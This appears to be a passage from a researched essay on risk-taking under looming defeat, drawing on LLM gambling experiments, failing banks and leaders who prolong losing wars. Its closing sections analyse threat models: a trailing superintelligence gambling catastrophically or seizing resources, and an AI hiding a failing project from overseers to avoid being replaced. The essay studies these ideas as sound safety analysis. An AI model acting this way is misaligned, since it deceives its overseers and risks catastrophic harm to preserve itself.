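Some of this apparent loss-chasing is arithmetic. If a model bets $30 of its $100, loses, and bets $30 again, its bet goes from 30% of its money to 43%, a relative rise of 43%. Lee and colleagues point out this problem. They also counted any fall in the share as zero, which raises the averages. Unchanged bets can't explain the rise after a win, because winning gives the model more money. The models therefore also bet more aggressively after some wins, so a wish to recover losses can't explain all of their behaviour.

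Another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, gives stronger evidence that losses matter. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the bet it chose at the start, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet each round. The maximum bet was $70 in both cases. With a fixed bet, the model usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could change its bet, it played about 16 rounds. In a similar comparison, letting Gemma-2-9B change its bet raised its bankruptcy rate from 1% to 15%.

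In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own profit target also raised the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. The models raised their targets during play in nearly half the games. If a model treats its target as a reference point, raising the target can turn a profit into a shortfall. However, explicitly telling the models to maximise the average payoff reduced the extra bankruptcies from free betting in every model that had them, so at least some of this behaviour is easy to change.

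### Would a more advanced AI keep a reference point?

Kenneth Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models learn the bias from human language, which he suggests already contains advice about when to take risks, in sayings such as "desperate times call for desperate measures". He tested five models and found that their willingness to take risks depended on both the kind of gains and losses in a scenario and how the scenario presented them. If he is right, an AI might take more risks when its situation resembles desperate ones described in its training data, even if framing doesn't affect its choices in a simple lottery.

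One reason to doubt this is that training already seems to push models towards choosing the option with the best average outcome. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of the same open models and found that those trained in mathematical reasoning followed the average much more closely. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models could usually calculate the averages too, but more often based their choice on the story instead. Of the answers that followed the average, 35% of GPT-4o's ignored the scenario altogether, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's.

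This may only show that newer models recognise when a question is an arithmetic problem. When Ge and colleagues gave models a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, all the leading models became somewhat more like people and less like average-maximisers. The change was modest for the leading reasoning models but large for most of the smaller open ones. A trailing AI would have to estimate its chances from messy evidence rather than stated probabilities.

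A more advanced AI might also remove the bias by reflecting on its own choices. In the $200 example, an agent with human-like attitudes takes a gamble with a 50% chance of success if it thinks of the settlement as losing $100, but refuses the same gamble if it thinks of the settlement as gaining $100, even though the outcomes are identical. An agent that noticed this would have a good reason to change, since a rival could otherwise steer its decisions by describing the settlement differently.

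But this argument applies only to a reference point that changes with how the options are described, and an AI could have a fixed one. It might always compare its computing power with the amount it had when it was first deployed, and care a great deal about getting back to that level. Its choices would then not depend on how the options were worded, and they could be perfectly consistent. Reflection would give it no obvious reason to stop gambling when it was below that level, unless it decided that the level was arbitrary.

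An AI without a reference point could still behave as though it had one. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) describes an agent that maximises its average long-run reward but suffers a catastrophe if its resources run out. At each step it chooses between a safe option and a risky one. When its resources are nearly gone, it chooses the safe option if they tend to grow, even though the risky one has the better average. If they tend to shrink, it chooses the risky option, even though the safe one shrinks them more slowly. This resembles the way people tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, but the agent does it because it plans ahead.

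So an AI could gamble for resurrection without the human bias toward risk when facing losses, and training the bias away would not prevent it. Developers could try to tell whether an AI was gambling because of the bias or because of a calculation by describing the same outcomes to it first as losses and then as gains. If it became much more cautious when they were described as gains, the reference point from which it measured gains and losses was probably shifting. If it still gambled, it might have a fixed reference point, or it might have worked out that the safe option would ruin it.

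## Do failing banks gamble because others bear the loss?

Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and owes its depositors 100. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the depositors are 5 short. The owners could instead put everything into a venture that has a 10% chance of paying 150 and otherwise pays 50. If it succeeds, they repay the depositors and keep 50. If it fails, the owners get nothing, as they would have anyway.

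| | Close the bank | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the assets | 95 | 60 |
| Average gain to the owners | 0 | 5 |
| Average loss to depositors or their insurer | 5 | 45 |

The gamble makes the bank worth 35 less on average, yet the owners prefer it because somebody else bears the loss.

The owners can ignore the loss because of limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose what they have invested but don't have to cover its debts. Without it, the owners in the example would owe 5 if they closed the bank and 50 if the venture failed. Their break-even chance would be 45% instead of zero, so they would refuse a gamble with a 10% chance of success.

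It has this effect only because the bank is already insolvent. If the assets were worth 120, the owners would keep 20 by closing the bank, while the gamble would be worth only 5 to them. They would want at least a 40% chance of success to take the gamble.

The same conflict exists in any company that has borrowed money. Shareholders own whatever the company is worth above its debts, and nothing if it is worth less. A wider spread of results therefore gives them more in good cases without increasing their losses in bad ones. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) trace this theory to 1970s work by Michael Jensen, William Meckling and others in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, a revised version of their 2019 paper.

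Ordinary lenders can anticipate this and charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan. Depositors whose money is insured have little reason to do either, and the insurer may not charge risky banks enough to make up for it. Banks also borrow far more than other companies. Debt funded over 90% of the assets of the banks that Ben-David and colleagues studied, compared with 52% for the non-financial firms in a study they cite.

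### The savings and loan crisis

Many American thrifts in the 1980s were in roughly the same position as the bank in the example. By the end of 1986, 441 of them were insolvent on their own books, and another 533 had capital of no more than 2% of their assets, according to Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*. Together these thrifts held 47% of the industry's assets. Between 1986 and 1995 the government closed or otherwise resolved 1,043 thrifts. The cost was $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of it, and the industry paid the rest.

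This is about half the figure that Romer and Weingast cited during the crisis. Curry and Shibut explain that some of the larger estimates included decades of interest on the government's borrowing, which can double or triple the total.

The crisis started because interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, and thrifts had to pay more for deposits while many of their existing loans earned a fixed rate. Gambling may help to explain why the losses then grew so much. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, estimates in its history of the period that closing the 415 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982 would have cost about $25 billion at the time. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) later put the cost of the whole crisis at $160.1 billion. However, the larger figure also covers thrifts that were still solvent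 in 1982, and property markets in Texas and elsewhere slumped after 1982.

Some owners bankrupted their thrifts on purpose for profit, which Akerlof and Romer call *looting*. They distinguish these owners, who "go broke", from owners who "go for broke", hoping that a risky investment will save the thrift. Suppose a thrift is worth $3 million, but lax accounting rules let its owner take out $8 million. The owner can borrow from insured depositors, take the $8 million and leave the insurer with the debts. The looter makes a certain profit and doesn't care whether the thrift's investments have any chance of succeeding.

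An owner who hopes a risky loan will save the bank still wants to know whether the borrower might repay it, which gives a way to tell gambling from looting. But Akerlof and Romer report that many thrifts didn't verify the information on loan applications, and some didn't even have borrowers fill them out. They conclude that gambling can't explain much of what happened.

It is unclear how much of the cost came from each. GAO (1989) examined 26 failed thrifts that accounted for over half of the insurer's estimated losses in the period it covered, and found that serious weaknesses in internal controls had contributed to nearly all the failures. The Los Angeles Times' *More Than a Whiff of Fraud* reports that GAO found fraud or criminal negligence in at least 70% of the thrifts it studied, while the Attorney General blamed fraud and insider abuse for up to 30% of failures in the whole industry.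 The GAO's thrifts were unusually costly failures, so the 70% figure may not apply to the rest. An owner could also have both lent carelessly and gambled.

### What distressed banks do

Economists have often assumed that gambling is normal for banks in trouble. Ben-David and colleagues quote a 2004 paper that lists it among "typical behaviors for banks experiencing financial distress". To test this assumption, Ben-David and colleagues used the quarterly accounts of 15,915 American commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014. Each period included a banking crisis.

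A bank counted as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on both its *equity ratio* and its *Z-score*. The equity ratio is the owners' capital as a share of the bank's assets. The Z-score estimates how large a shock the bank could survive by comparing its capital and earnings with how much its earnings vary. About 4% of the quarterly records in the first period and 3% in the second met both conditions. These banks were roughly ten times as likely as the average bank to fail within three years.

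On average, distressed banks borrowed less and took less risk over the following year, the opposite of what we would expect if gambling were the usual response. Outside the crisis years, their equity ratios rose by about 0.8 percentage points compared with those of other banks, a large change given that their average ratio was only 4.3% in the first period and 5.7% in the second. In the first period they cut their loans by about 9% and their dividends by about a quarter. Their earnings also became steadier. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks paid slightly lower interest rates and that their deposits shrank, contrary to the usual story of the savings and loan crisis, in which desperate institutions offered high rates to attract money for risky loans.

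Banks that gambled and lost may have disappeared from the data by the end of the year, so Ben-David and colleagues repeated the analysis over a single quarter, when fewer banks had time to fail, and got similar results. They also looked separately at banks that later failed. These banks shrank too, and their equity ratios fell mainly because they were losing money faster than they could replace it. In the first period, though, they paid higher deposit rates than other distressed banks, which is more consistent with gambling.

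They argue that owners do have an incentive to gamble, but that the pressures against it are stronger. Managers may lose their jobs and reputations if the bank fails, so they can be more cautious than shareholders would like. Customers and trading partners avoid a bank that seems reckless. Regulators can intervene, and a bank that survives keeps a valuable business.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that most distressed banks gamble, but they are averages, so a desperate minority could still have gambled. They also can't show what the banks would have done without deposit insurance. The sample covers commercial banks, not the thrifts that made gambling for resurrection famous. The average distressed bank also still had some capital, so its owners had more to lose than the owners in the example, whose bank was already insolvent.

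Ben-David and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. One found that American banks whose share prices had slumped made their assets riskier. Another followed Italian banks after large falls in profit and found that about a third recovered, typically by cutting credit to their riskiest borrowers.

A failed bank's risky loans may also date from before it was in trouble. Correia, Luck and Verner (*Failing Banks*, 2025) studied more than 5,000 US bank failures between 1863 and 2024. In the decade before failing, the banks typically grew quickly and then shrank, and their losses often followed a period of rapid lending. Someone who saw only the bad loans at the end might conclude that a bank had gambled to save itself, when it had taken the risk while it was doing well.

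The clearest recent evidence for gambling comes from 2022, when rising interest rates reduced the value of banks' long-term bonds and loans. Banks can protect themselves by buying *hedges*, contracts that gain value when rates rise. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that riskier banks reduced their hedging as rates went up. Silicon Valley Bank hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and 0.4% a year later, a few months before it collapsed.

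A weak bank could sell hedges that had become profitable, booking a gain and betting that rates would soon fall. If rates kept rising, the deposit insurer could bear part of the loss. Granja and colleagues offer this only as a possible motive, and a bank might also have sold its hedges because it sincerely expected rates to fall. But the case shows how a bank can gamble without making new loans, so measures such as loan growth and dividends could easily miss it.

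### Capital, licences and early closure

Regulators can weaken the incentive to gamble by requiring owners to put in more of their own money. In the example, the gamble is worth 5 to the owners, so they would refuse it if they had more than 5 of capital in the bank. A capital requirement also reduces how much of any loss the insurer has to cover.

A valuable banking licence has a similar effect. Suppose the bank is just solvent, with assets worth exactly 100, and its licence will bring in profits worth another 10 if it stays open. The owners have 10 if they carry on as usual. The gamble gives them a 10% chance of 60 (the 50 from the venture plus the licence), which is worth only 6 on average. Without the licence, they would take the gamble. Ben-David and colleagues review studies that find more risk-taking among banks whose licences are worth less. But a bank in serious trouble usually has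 poor prospects, so its licence may lose its value just when regulators most need it to discourage gambling.

Correia and colleagues found that banks with more capital were less likely to fail. This doesn't show that capital stopped them from gambling, since a bank with more capital can also absorb larger losses from ordinary bad luck.

Capital rules also depend on honest accounts. American banks can record a bond at its original cost if they say they intend to hold it to maturity. In 2021 and 2022 they moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category. Granja and colleagues estimate that this let them avoid recognising $175 billion in losses. Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were especially likely to do this. A bank could therefore appear to have enough capital when its owners had very little left to lose.

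Regulators can also act before the owners' capital is gone. In the example, they would have to step in before the assets fell to 105. In response to the savings and loan crisis, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to restrict weak banks more tightly as their capital falls. An undercapitalised bank can't pay dividends and must produce a plan to rebuild its capital, and regulators are supposed to close failing banks before they can do much damage to the insurance fund.

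The evidence on this law is mixed. Soon after it passed, distressed banks raised their equity ratios, relative to healthy banks, by over 50% more than they had before. But Ben-David and colleagues found no such improvement in the second period they studied, although the law was still in force. Distressed banks were also reducing their risk before 1991, and leaving out the banks that the law restricted made little difference to the results. Early closure may have helped, but it can't be the main reason most distressed banks were cautious.

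### An AI that stops when its budget runs out

An AI agent could face the same incentive without owning shares or having any legal protection. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has a budget and tries to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of rounds. Each reward or loss changes the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and collects nothing more.

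The agent therefore can't lose more than it has. If its budget is b and an outcome has reward R, the agent experiences

max(−b, R)

which Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the *clipped* reward. With a budget of 10, a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10. The person the agent works for may still suffer the other 90.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. A satisfied user is worth 10 to the assistant, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and one round left.

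| Action | Possible results | Average with full losses | Average with clipped losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant prefers the very detailed one. Either kind of failure would use up its budget, so it picks the answer that is less likely to fail and ignores how bad the failure would be. It doesn't like risk for its own sake. With one round left, it would switch to the moderate answer only if its budget were above 50, because a larger budget would make it bear more of the worst loss.

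A harsher penalty wouldn't change the assistant's choice, because it would still count the loss as 10 even if the designer made a very dissatisfied user worth −1,000. Raising the reward for a satisfied user wouldn't help either, since the very detailed answer satisfies users more often. The designer could instead make the neutral result worth more than 9, so that the assistant would prefer to ask for more detail. This resembles paying an AI so that it has something to lose. But it works only because asking for more detail never produces the same results as the very detailed answer, and an agent may not always have such an option.

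A long future makes the same agent more cautious, as the licence does for the bank, because the agent would lose all its later rewards if it failed now. Suppose surviving this round is worth a further F to the assistant, whichever option it chooses. Asking for more detail is then worth 1 + F, because the assistant always survives. The very detailed answer is worth 9 + 0.95F. Asking is better once F is above 160, since a 5% chance of losing the future then outweighs the extra 8 from the detailed answer.

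In the full model, F also depends on how much budget the assistant has left. A cautious assistant rebuilds its budget by only 1 each round, so it may have to give up better rewards for a long time. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' calculations, it abandons the risky answer only once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large enough budget, the assistant chooses the action with the highest average reward.

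They also tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on a small game. The player starts with $1 and chooses a coin each round. A silver coin pays $1 for certain, a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and a player who runs out of money has to stop. Over three rounds, a player who starts with gold ends with about $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver, because the player has only $1 to lose on the first gold coin. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start.

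Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one when they could think for as long as they needed. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the short game too. Two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both games. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it is weak evidence of how models behave when they really risk being shut down. But it does suggest that better reasoning can make a model more likely to notice that it won't have to bear its losses.

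The model is simple, with a single resource and an agent that knows all the odds and calculates perfectly. An agent that misjudged its budget, or wasn't sure whether running out would end everything, might behave differently.

### Is a trailing superintelligence like a failing bank?

A trailing superintelligence could resemble the bank in the example. It can't lose more computing power than it has, and it might not care about the people a failed gamble would harm. If it would already lose everything by failing, a larger penalty of the same kind would have no effect, just as voters can't remove a political leader from office twice. An AI that expects defeat also expects a shorter future, which removes the budget-limited agent's best reason to be careful. A company running the AI may also have limited liability in the legal sense, and a catastrophe could easily cost far more than the company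 is worth.

The biggest difference is that Jarne Ornia and colleagues' agent values only the reward it collects before it stops, while a superintelligence might have aims that extend beyond its own survival. For example, an AI that wanted to preserve the world's forests would count the forests destroyed by a failed gamble as a loss even after its budget ran out and it stopped operating. It might therefore refuse a gamble that the budget-limited agent would accept. A legislature can change a bank owner's liability by passing a law, but changing what an AI counts as a loss would mean changing its aims.

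The reassuring evidence from distressed banks may not apply to an AI either. Bank managers have careers to protect, and owners usually have other wealth and can start again. A superintelligence that expected to lose permanently might have nothing similar to preserve. Its developer's staff, chip suppliers and customers might restrain it while it still depended on them, much as regulators and depositors restrain a bank. But they would need to notice the gamble in time, and economists struggle to detect gambling even in banks that publish accounts every quarter.

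Early closure would also be harder in an AI race. Regulators have legal authority over a failing bank, and its owners can survive the closure. A front-runner has no such authority over its rival, and trying to shut the rival down early might bring about the defeat that the rival would gamble to avoid.

A trailing superintelligence might also behave more like a looter than a gambler. If spending resources now could advance its aims, it could use up its computing power and money before the front-runner took them. This might leave less for everyone else, but the AI would not need to risk a catastrophe on a long shot. An AI that could achieve nothing without lasting control would not have this option.

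## Why do political leaders gamble in wars they are losing?

A political leader who is losing a war can gamble with soldiers' lives and the country's territory, much as the owners of an insolvent bank gamble with depositors' money. Accepting defeat may end the leader's career or life, even when it would clearly be better for everyone else.

### Voters who judge by results

A simplified example shows how Downs and Rocke's argument works. Some opportunities for war have an 80% chance of success and others only 30%. The leader can tell which is which, but the voters can't. Staying in office is worth 1 to the leader, and fighting a war adds 0.5 in glory, however it ends. The voters remove any leader who fights a war and doesn't win it.

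Staying at peace is then worth 1 to the leader. A war with a 30% chance of success is worth only 0.8 (0.3 plus 0.5), so the leader avoids it. A war with an 80% chance is worth 1.3, so the leader fights. The voters' rule prevents reckless wars, but one in five of the promising wars still fails, and the voters then remove a leader who made a good decision.

Now suppose a war has gone badly and the chance of winning has fallen to 10%. Making peace would leave the country 10 units worse off. Fighting on would leave it no worse off if it won and 30 units worse off if it lost, an average loss of 27. Well-informed voters would choose peace. The leader would lose office by making peace, but has a 10% chance of keeping it by fighting on.

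If the voters promised to spare any leader who makes peace early, a leader could start a war with a 30% chance of success, enjoy the glory, and make peace as soon as things went wrong. That would be worth 1.5 to the leader, so the voters would get more reckless wars. They can't easily stop leaders from prolonging bad wars without also making it safer to start them.

### The S-shaped chance of staying in office

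Leaders may gamble even when nobody is hiding anything. In Goemans and Fey's model, both sides and their supporters know how the war is going. Its outcome, x, runs from 0 for total defeat to 1 for complete victory. The leader stays in office with the backing of at least half of n people, who might be voters, party members or army officers. Each of them backs the leader with probability s(x), which rises with the outcome. The leader's chance of staying in office is approximately

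Φ(√n × (s(x) − 1/2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. With 200 people, and a probability of support equal to the outcome, the formula gives:

| Outcome of the war | Chance of staying in office |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% |

On a graph, these figures form an S, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose the war is heading for 0.4, which would give the leader an 8% chance of staying in office. A gamble with a two-thirds chance of 0.6 and a one-third chance of total defeat has the same average outcome for the country, but raises the leader's chance of staying in office to about 61%. If the war were heading for 0.6, the same leader would refuse a gamble with equal chances of 0.4 and 0.8, because it would cut the chance of staying in office from 92% to 54%.

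The formula makes support vary more than it would if 200 people each decided independently. An exact calculation for that case gives the leader a 0.3% chance with the sure outcome and 67% with the gamble, so the incentive to gamble is even stronger.

The leader would also accept much worse odds. Under the approximate formula, a gamble between 0.6 and total defeat breaks even for the leader when the chance of getting 0.6 is about 8.5%. At those odds, the country's average outcome falls from 0.4 to 0.05.

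Even so, a desperate leader doesn't need to aim for complete victory, and can take enormous risks for a fairly modest goal. Among gambles that average 0.4, the best one for the leader aims for about 0.61 and risks total defeat. Aiming higher would be less likely to succeed and would hardly make the leader's position any safer. The leader accepts the risk of total defeat because a leader who would probably lose office at 0.4 loses little more at 0.

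Supporters would be better off if they could promise not to punish a leader who started from a weak position. But Goemans and Fey point out that the supporters would have no reason to keep this promise once the war had gone badly.

### When the winning side will pay to prevent a gamble

The winning side could prevent the gamble by offering better terms than the losing side expects to get by fighting on. But the winning side's leader may also lose office for making the extra concessions.

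Suppose the losing side expects to get 30% of what is at stake, and the winning side's leader needs 50% for an even chance of staying in office. The table compares two losing leaders, one who needs 40% for an even chance and one who needs 67%. In both cases, each side has 200 supporters and the losing leader would choose the best available gamble.

| | Losing leader needs 40% | Losing leader needs 67% |
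|---|---|---|
| Share that would prevent the gamble | 41% | 63% |
| Winning leader's chance of staying in office after giving up that share | 90% | 3% |
| Winning leader's chance of staying in office if the gamble goes ahead | 72% | 63% |

The winning leader should make the offer in the first case but not in the second. Goemans and Fey prove more generally that, with large numbers of supporters, the winning side makes the offer if the war's outcome matters more to its own leader's survival than to the losing leader's. So the leaders who need the most generous terms are the least likely to get them.

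This result assumes that the winning side makes the offer. If only the losing side can make one, the winning side rejects any offer worse than what it expects to get by fighting, and the losing leader gambles.

### Germany's submarine decision in 1917

Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries. Germany had tried it in February 1915 and March 1916, but backed down both times after neutral countries, especially the United States, protested and made threats.

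By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war. General Erich Ludendorff, who directed the army with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had "seemed inevitable" if the war lasted. An Austro-Hungarian diplomat reported that the Germans saw no prospect of success for themselves and their allies if the war continued after 1917. Britain's senior general, William Robertson, was confident of eventual victory but warned that it might not come that year.

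The terms on offer were harsh. On 12 December Germany and its allies had proposed peace talks without giving specific conditions. President Woodrow Wilson then asked all the warring countries to state their terms. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, answered on 19 December with a demand for "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The main guarantee was the destruction of Prussian militarism and the removal of the military caste behind it. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse, and before the end of the month their cabinet heard that unrestricted submarine warfare would probably resume.

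Even a moderate defeat looked disastrous to Germany's rulers. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the government did not want to share power with them. They hoped to reward the public with annexed land and make their enemies pay for the war. They feared that a peace that brought only higher taxes would topple the monarchy. Britain's leaders could satisfy workers with political rights instead, and in 1918 they more than doubled the number of people who could vote. In the model's terms, Germany's leaders needed a larger share of the spoils to survive, so Britain would have had to concede a lot to get them to accept peace.

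The navy argued that submarines could weaken Britain enough to force it to negotiate before the United States could intervene effectively. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence as a great power. He asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong. They asked in return what position he expected to be in by autumn if Germany had not made proper use of its submarines.

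Bethmann Hollweg's job was also at risk. A member of parliament wrote in his diary on 20 December that the chancellor would soon lose office unless he gave in. On 8 January, Hindenburg, Ludendorff and the head of the naval staff agreed to go ahead with the submarine campaign. Hindenburg said, "We count upon war with America". The Kaiser and his advisers approved the plan the next day, and the campaign began on 1 February. German submarines sank several American ships, and in March American newspapers published a secret German offer of an alliance to Mexico. Wilson asked Congress to declare war on 2 April.

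Ludendorff's aims were fairly modest, as the model would predict. He hoped a shortage of shipping would make Britain ready for "a sensible peace", but did not expect to defeat Britain completely. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign minister, said he would be the first to reject the submarine plan if somebody showed him another way to get a reasonable peace. This suggests better terms might have prevented the gamble. Germany lost the war, and a revolution in November 1918 ended the monarchy its rulers had been trying to save.

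Goemans and Fey consider two other explanations. One is that Germany was trying to show its resolve. They reject this because the two earlier campaigns had already sent the same signal. Their argument is not fully convincing, because Germany had backed down both times, and going ahead at the risk of war with America would have shown much more resolve. But the generals' private discussions give little sign that they mainly wanted to send a message.

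The other explanation is that Germany wanted a stronger position because it didn't trust its enemies to keep a peace agreement (a commitment problem between rivals). Goemans and Fey find no evidence that this fear had recently grown. Germany's new demands were mostly economic, and it was willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions, even though doing so would have made Germany harder to defend.

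The generals may simply have thought submarines gave Germany its best chance, whoever governed it. Ludendorff called them the only means left of winning within a reasonable time, which fits both a sincere military judgement and an attempt to save the regime. Goemans and Fey show that officials knew failure could lead to a far worse defeat. It is harder to show that these officials expected the submarine campaign to leave Germany no better off on average. Prospect theory might also explain the decision, if they saw anything short of the promised victory as a loss.

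Goemans and Fey acknowledge that a single case can't replace a statistical test. They also suggest that the submarine campaign was one of a series of German gambles, from attempts to start a revolution in Russia in 1915 to the offensives of 1918. After the first of those offensives failed, Germany launched four more.

### Do insecure leaders really take more risks?

In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared how leaders of democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes fared after losing wars. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and also face exile, prison or death whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous, so they had little reason to accept a moderate defeat. Wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more people in battle on both sides, as we would expect if their leaders were gambling.

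However, the evidence suggests that leaders are less likely to start conflicts when they risk losing office. In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans (2003) analysed 7,776 yearly records of 1,364 leaders who held office between 1919 and 1992. They estimated how the risk of losing office affected the chance of starting an international crisis, while allowing for the effect of crises on that risk. An average leader had about a 1% chance of starting a crisis in any year. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start one as leaders with a high risk.

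This is strong evidence against the idea that insecure leaders often start conflicts to save themselves. Chiozza and Goemans also found that leaders who won a conflict were less likely to lose office. Insecure leaders therefore had a reason to gamble, but they seldom did.

However, most leaders deciding whether to start a crisis are not already losing a war. An unpopular leader at peace may still have several months in power and a comfortable retirement to protect, which is much more than a leader who will be overthrown for accepting defeat has. Insecurity could therefore make leaders reluctant to start conflicts, even though leaders who would be personally punished for defeat are reluctant to end them.

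A leader's fate after losing office also matters. Debs and Goemans argue that democratic leaders are better able to avoid war because they fare relatively well after leaving office, and because their time in power depends relatively little on how a war ends. They report that their theory correctly predicts which types of non-democratic regime become involved in wars. Chiozza and Goemans had instead attributed the peacefulness of democracies to their leaders' greater risk of losing office. The two explanations have different implications for a leader who is already losing a war, because a greater risk of losing office makes accepting defeat less attractive, while a safe retirement makes it more attractive.

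Downs and Rocke's account depends on voters punishing defeat. But Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, cite a 2004 study by Chiozza and Goemans in which defeat shortened the time in office of autocratic and mixed-regime leaders but not of democratic ones. If that is right, democratic leaders may have less reason to prolong losing wars than the account suggests.

But averages for each type of regime may hide differences between leaders. *War outcomes and leader tenure* argues that a leader's fate depends on whether people hold them responsible for entering the war and whether anyone has the power to remove them. *Peace at What Price?* makes a similar argument and reports that leaders with a credible link to the decision to go to war are significantly more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win.

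Responsibility seems to matter in civil wars too. Prorok studied civil wars between 1980 and 2010 and found that leaders responsible for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions. Their wars were also more likely to reach extreme outcomes, which is what we would expect if these leaders kept taking large risks. A new leader who did not start the war might find it easier to make peace. But a country may also choose a new leader because it already wants peace, so a settlement after a change of leader would not prove that the old leader had been gambling.

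### Generals, exile and a safe way out

A general can face the same pressures as a head of government. In Kedziora and Stone's model, a general receives information that the ruler can't see about whether conditions favour an attack. The ruler sees the result of any battle and then decides whether to keep the general. An attack can win or lose ground, while defending always holds the current position.

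A general who would be severely punished if dismissed may ignore information about whether conditions favour battle. Generals with a good reputation may avoid battle even when conditions are favourable, because a defeat could ruin that reputation. Generals whom the ruler already blames for past defeats may have to attack even when conditions are bad, because the ruler will otherwise dismiss them. The threat of punishment can therefore make generals too cautious at first and reckless after their first defeats.

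The payoffs in the model give the general another reason to attack. The general is punished if dismissed but not if the war ends in total defeat, presumably because the ruler would no longer be there to impose the punishment. Generals who can count on a safe retirement have reason to use their information and attack only when the odds are good. Kedziora and Stone argue that democracies can promise a safe retirement more credibly, and illustrate the difference with Churchill's and Hitler's treatment of their generals. The examples fit the model, though the two countries' generals also fought under very different conditions.

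Exile might give a losing leader the same kind of safety. Krcmaric compares Idi Amin of Uganda with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya. Amin fled in 1979 as rebels and Tanzanian troops advanced on his capital, and he eventually settled comfortably in Saudi Arabia. Gaddafi fought to the death in 2011, although several countries had offered him sanctuary. Some commentators think the threat of international prosecution made exile look less safe to Gaddafi and so prolonged the war.

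Two cases can't show that safe exile shortens wars. Gaddafi might have believed he could still win, or preferred death to giving up power. Goemans's results are consistent with the idea that leaders fight on when they expect a terrible fate after defeat. But he counted exile as a punishment, along with prison and death. A leader who could otherwise retire at home would probably dislike exile, while one who expected execution might welcome it.

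An offer of exile is more likely to end a war if it expires when the leader fights on. Suppose keeping power is worth 1 to a leader, exile 0.4 and death 0. If the leader can go into exile now but will die if the war is lost, fighting on is the better bet only when the chance of winning is above 40%. If exile will still be available after a defeat, any chance of winning makes fighting on the better bet, because the leader can gamble first and flee later. The leader also has to believe the offer, since a host country could later hand them over.

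Safe exile may also make war more likely, because leaders who know they can retire comfortably after losing have less reason to avoid starting a war. The voters in Downs and Rocke's model faced the same problem when they considered sparing leaders who made peace early.

### A leader's gamble and a country's gamble

These cases mix two kinds of gamble. Some leaders gamble to save themselves even though the gamble is bad for their country, and well-informed citizens would stop them if they could. But a country as a whole can also have good reason to gamble. If an invader planned to kill everyone, even a perfectly informed public, and a leader who shared all its interests, might support a desperate attack with a 5% chance of success.

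Germany's leaders probably gambled more to protect themselves than to protect the country. Most Germans could have lived under a reformed government after a moderate defeat, but members of the ruling class expected to lose their power and perhaps their lives. Lloyd George's terms would still have greatly harmed the whole country, so the leaders also had national reasons to gamble.

An AI acting for itself would decide more like a country facing destruction than like a political leader, because it would have no voters to deceive and no separate public it was supposed to serve. Better information for citizens or a safer retirement for heads of government would change its incentives only if they also changed what the AI itself would keep after defeat.

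An AI working for a company or government could be more like Kedziora and Stone's general. Suppose its overseers can't follow its reasoning, and they replace it whenever a project fails. If it cares about staying in operation, it may hide that a plan is failing or try something desperate to rescue the project. Its overseers could reduce this incentive by judging its decisions on what it knew at the time, or by making replacement less harmful to its aims. But they would need to tell an honest failure from a reckless one, which Downs and Rocke's voters can't do.

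## Do today's AI systems take more risks when they are losing?

Programs that play board games are the easiest AI systems to study for this question, because their designers decide exactly what counts as success. In Go, the player who controls more of the board wins. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it treated losing by half a point as no better than losing by fifty.

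### Go programs that care only about winning

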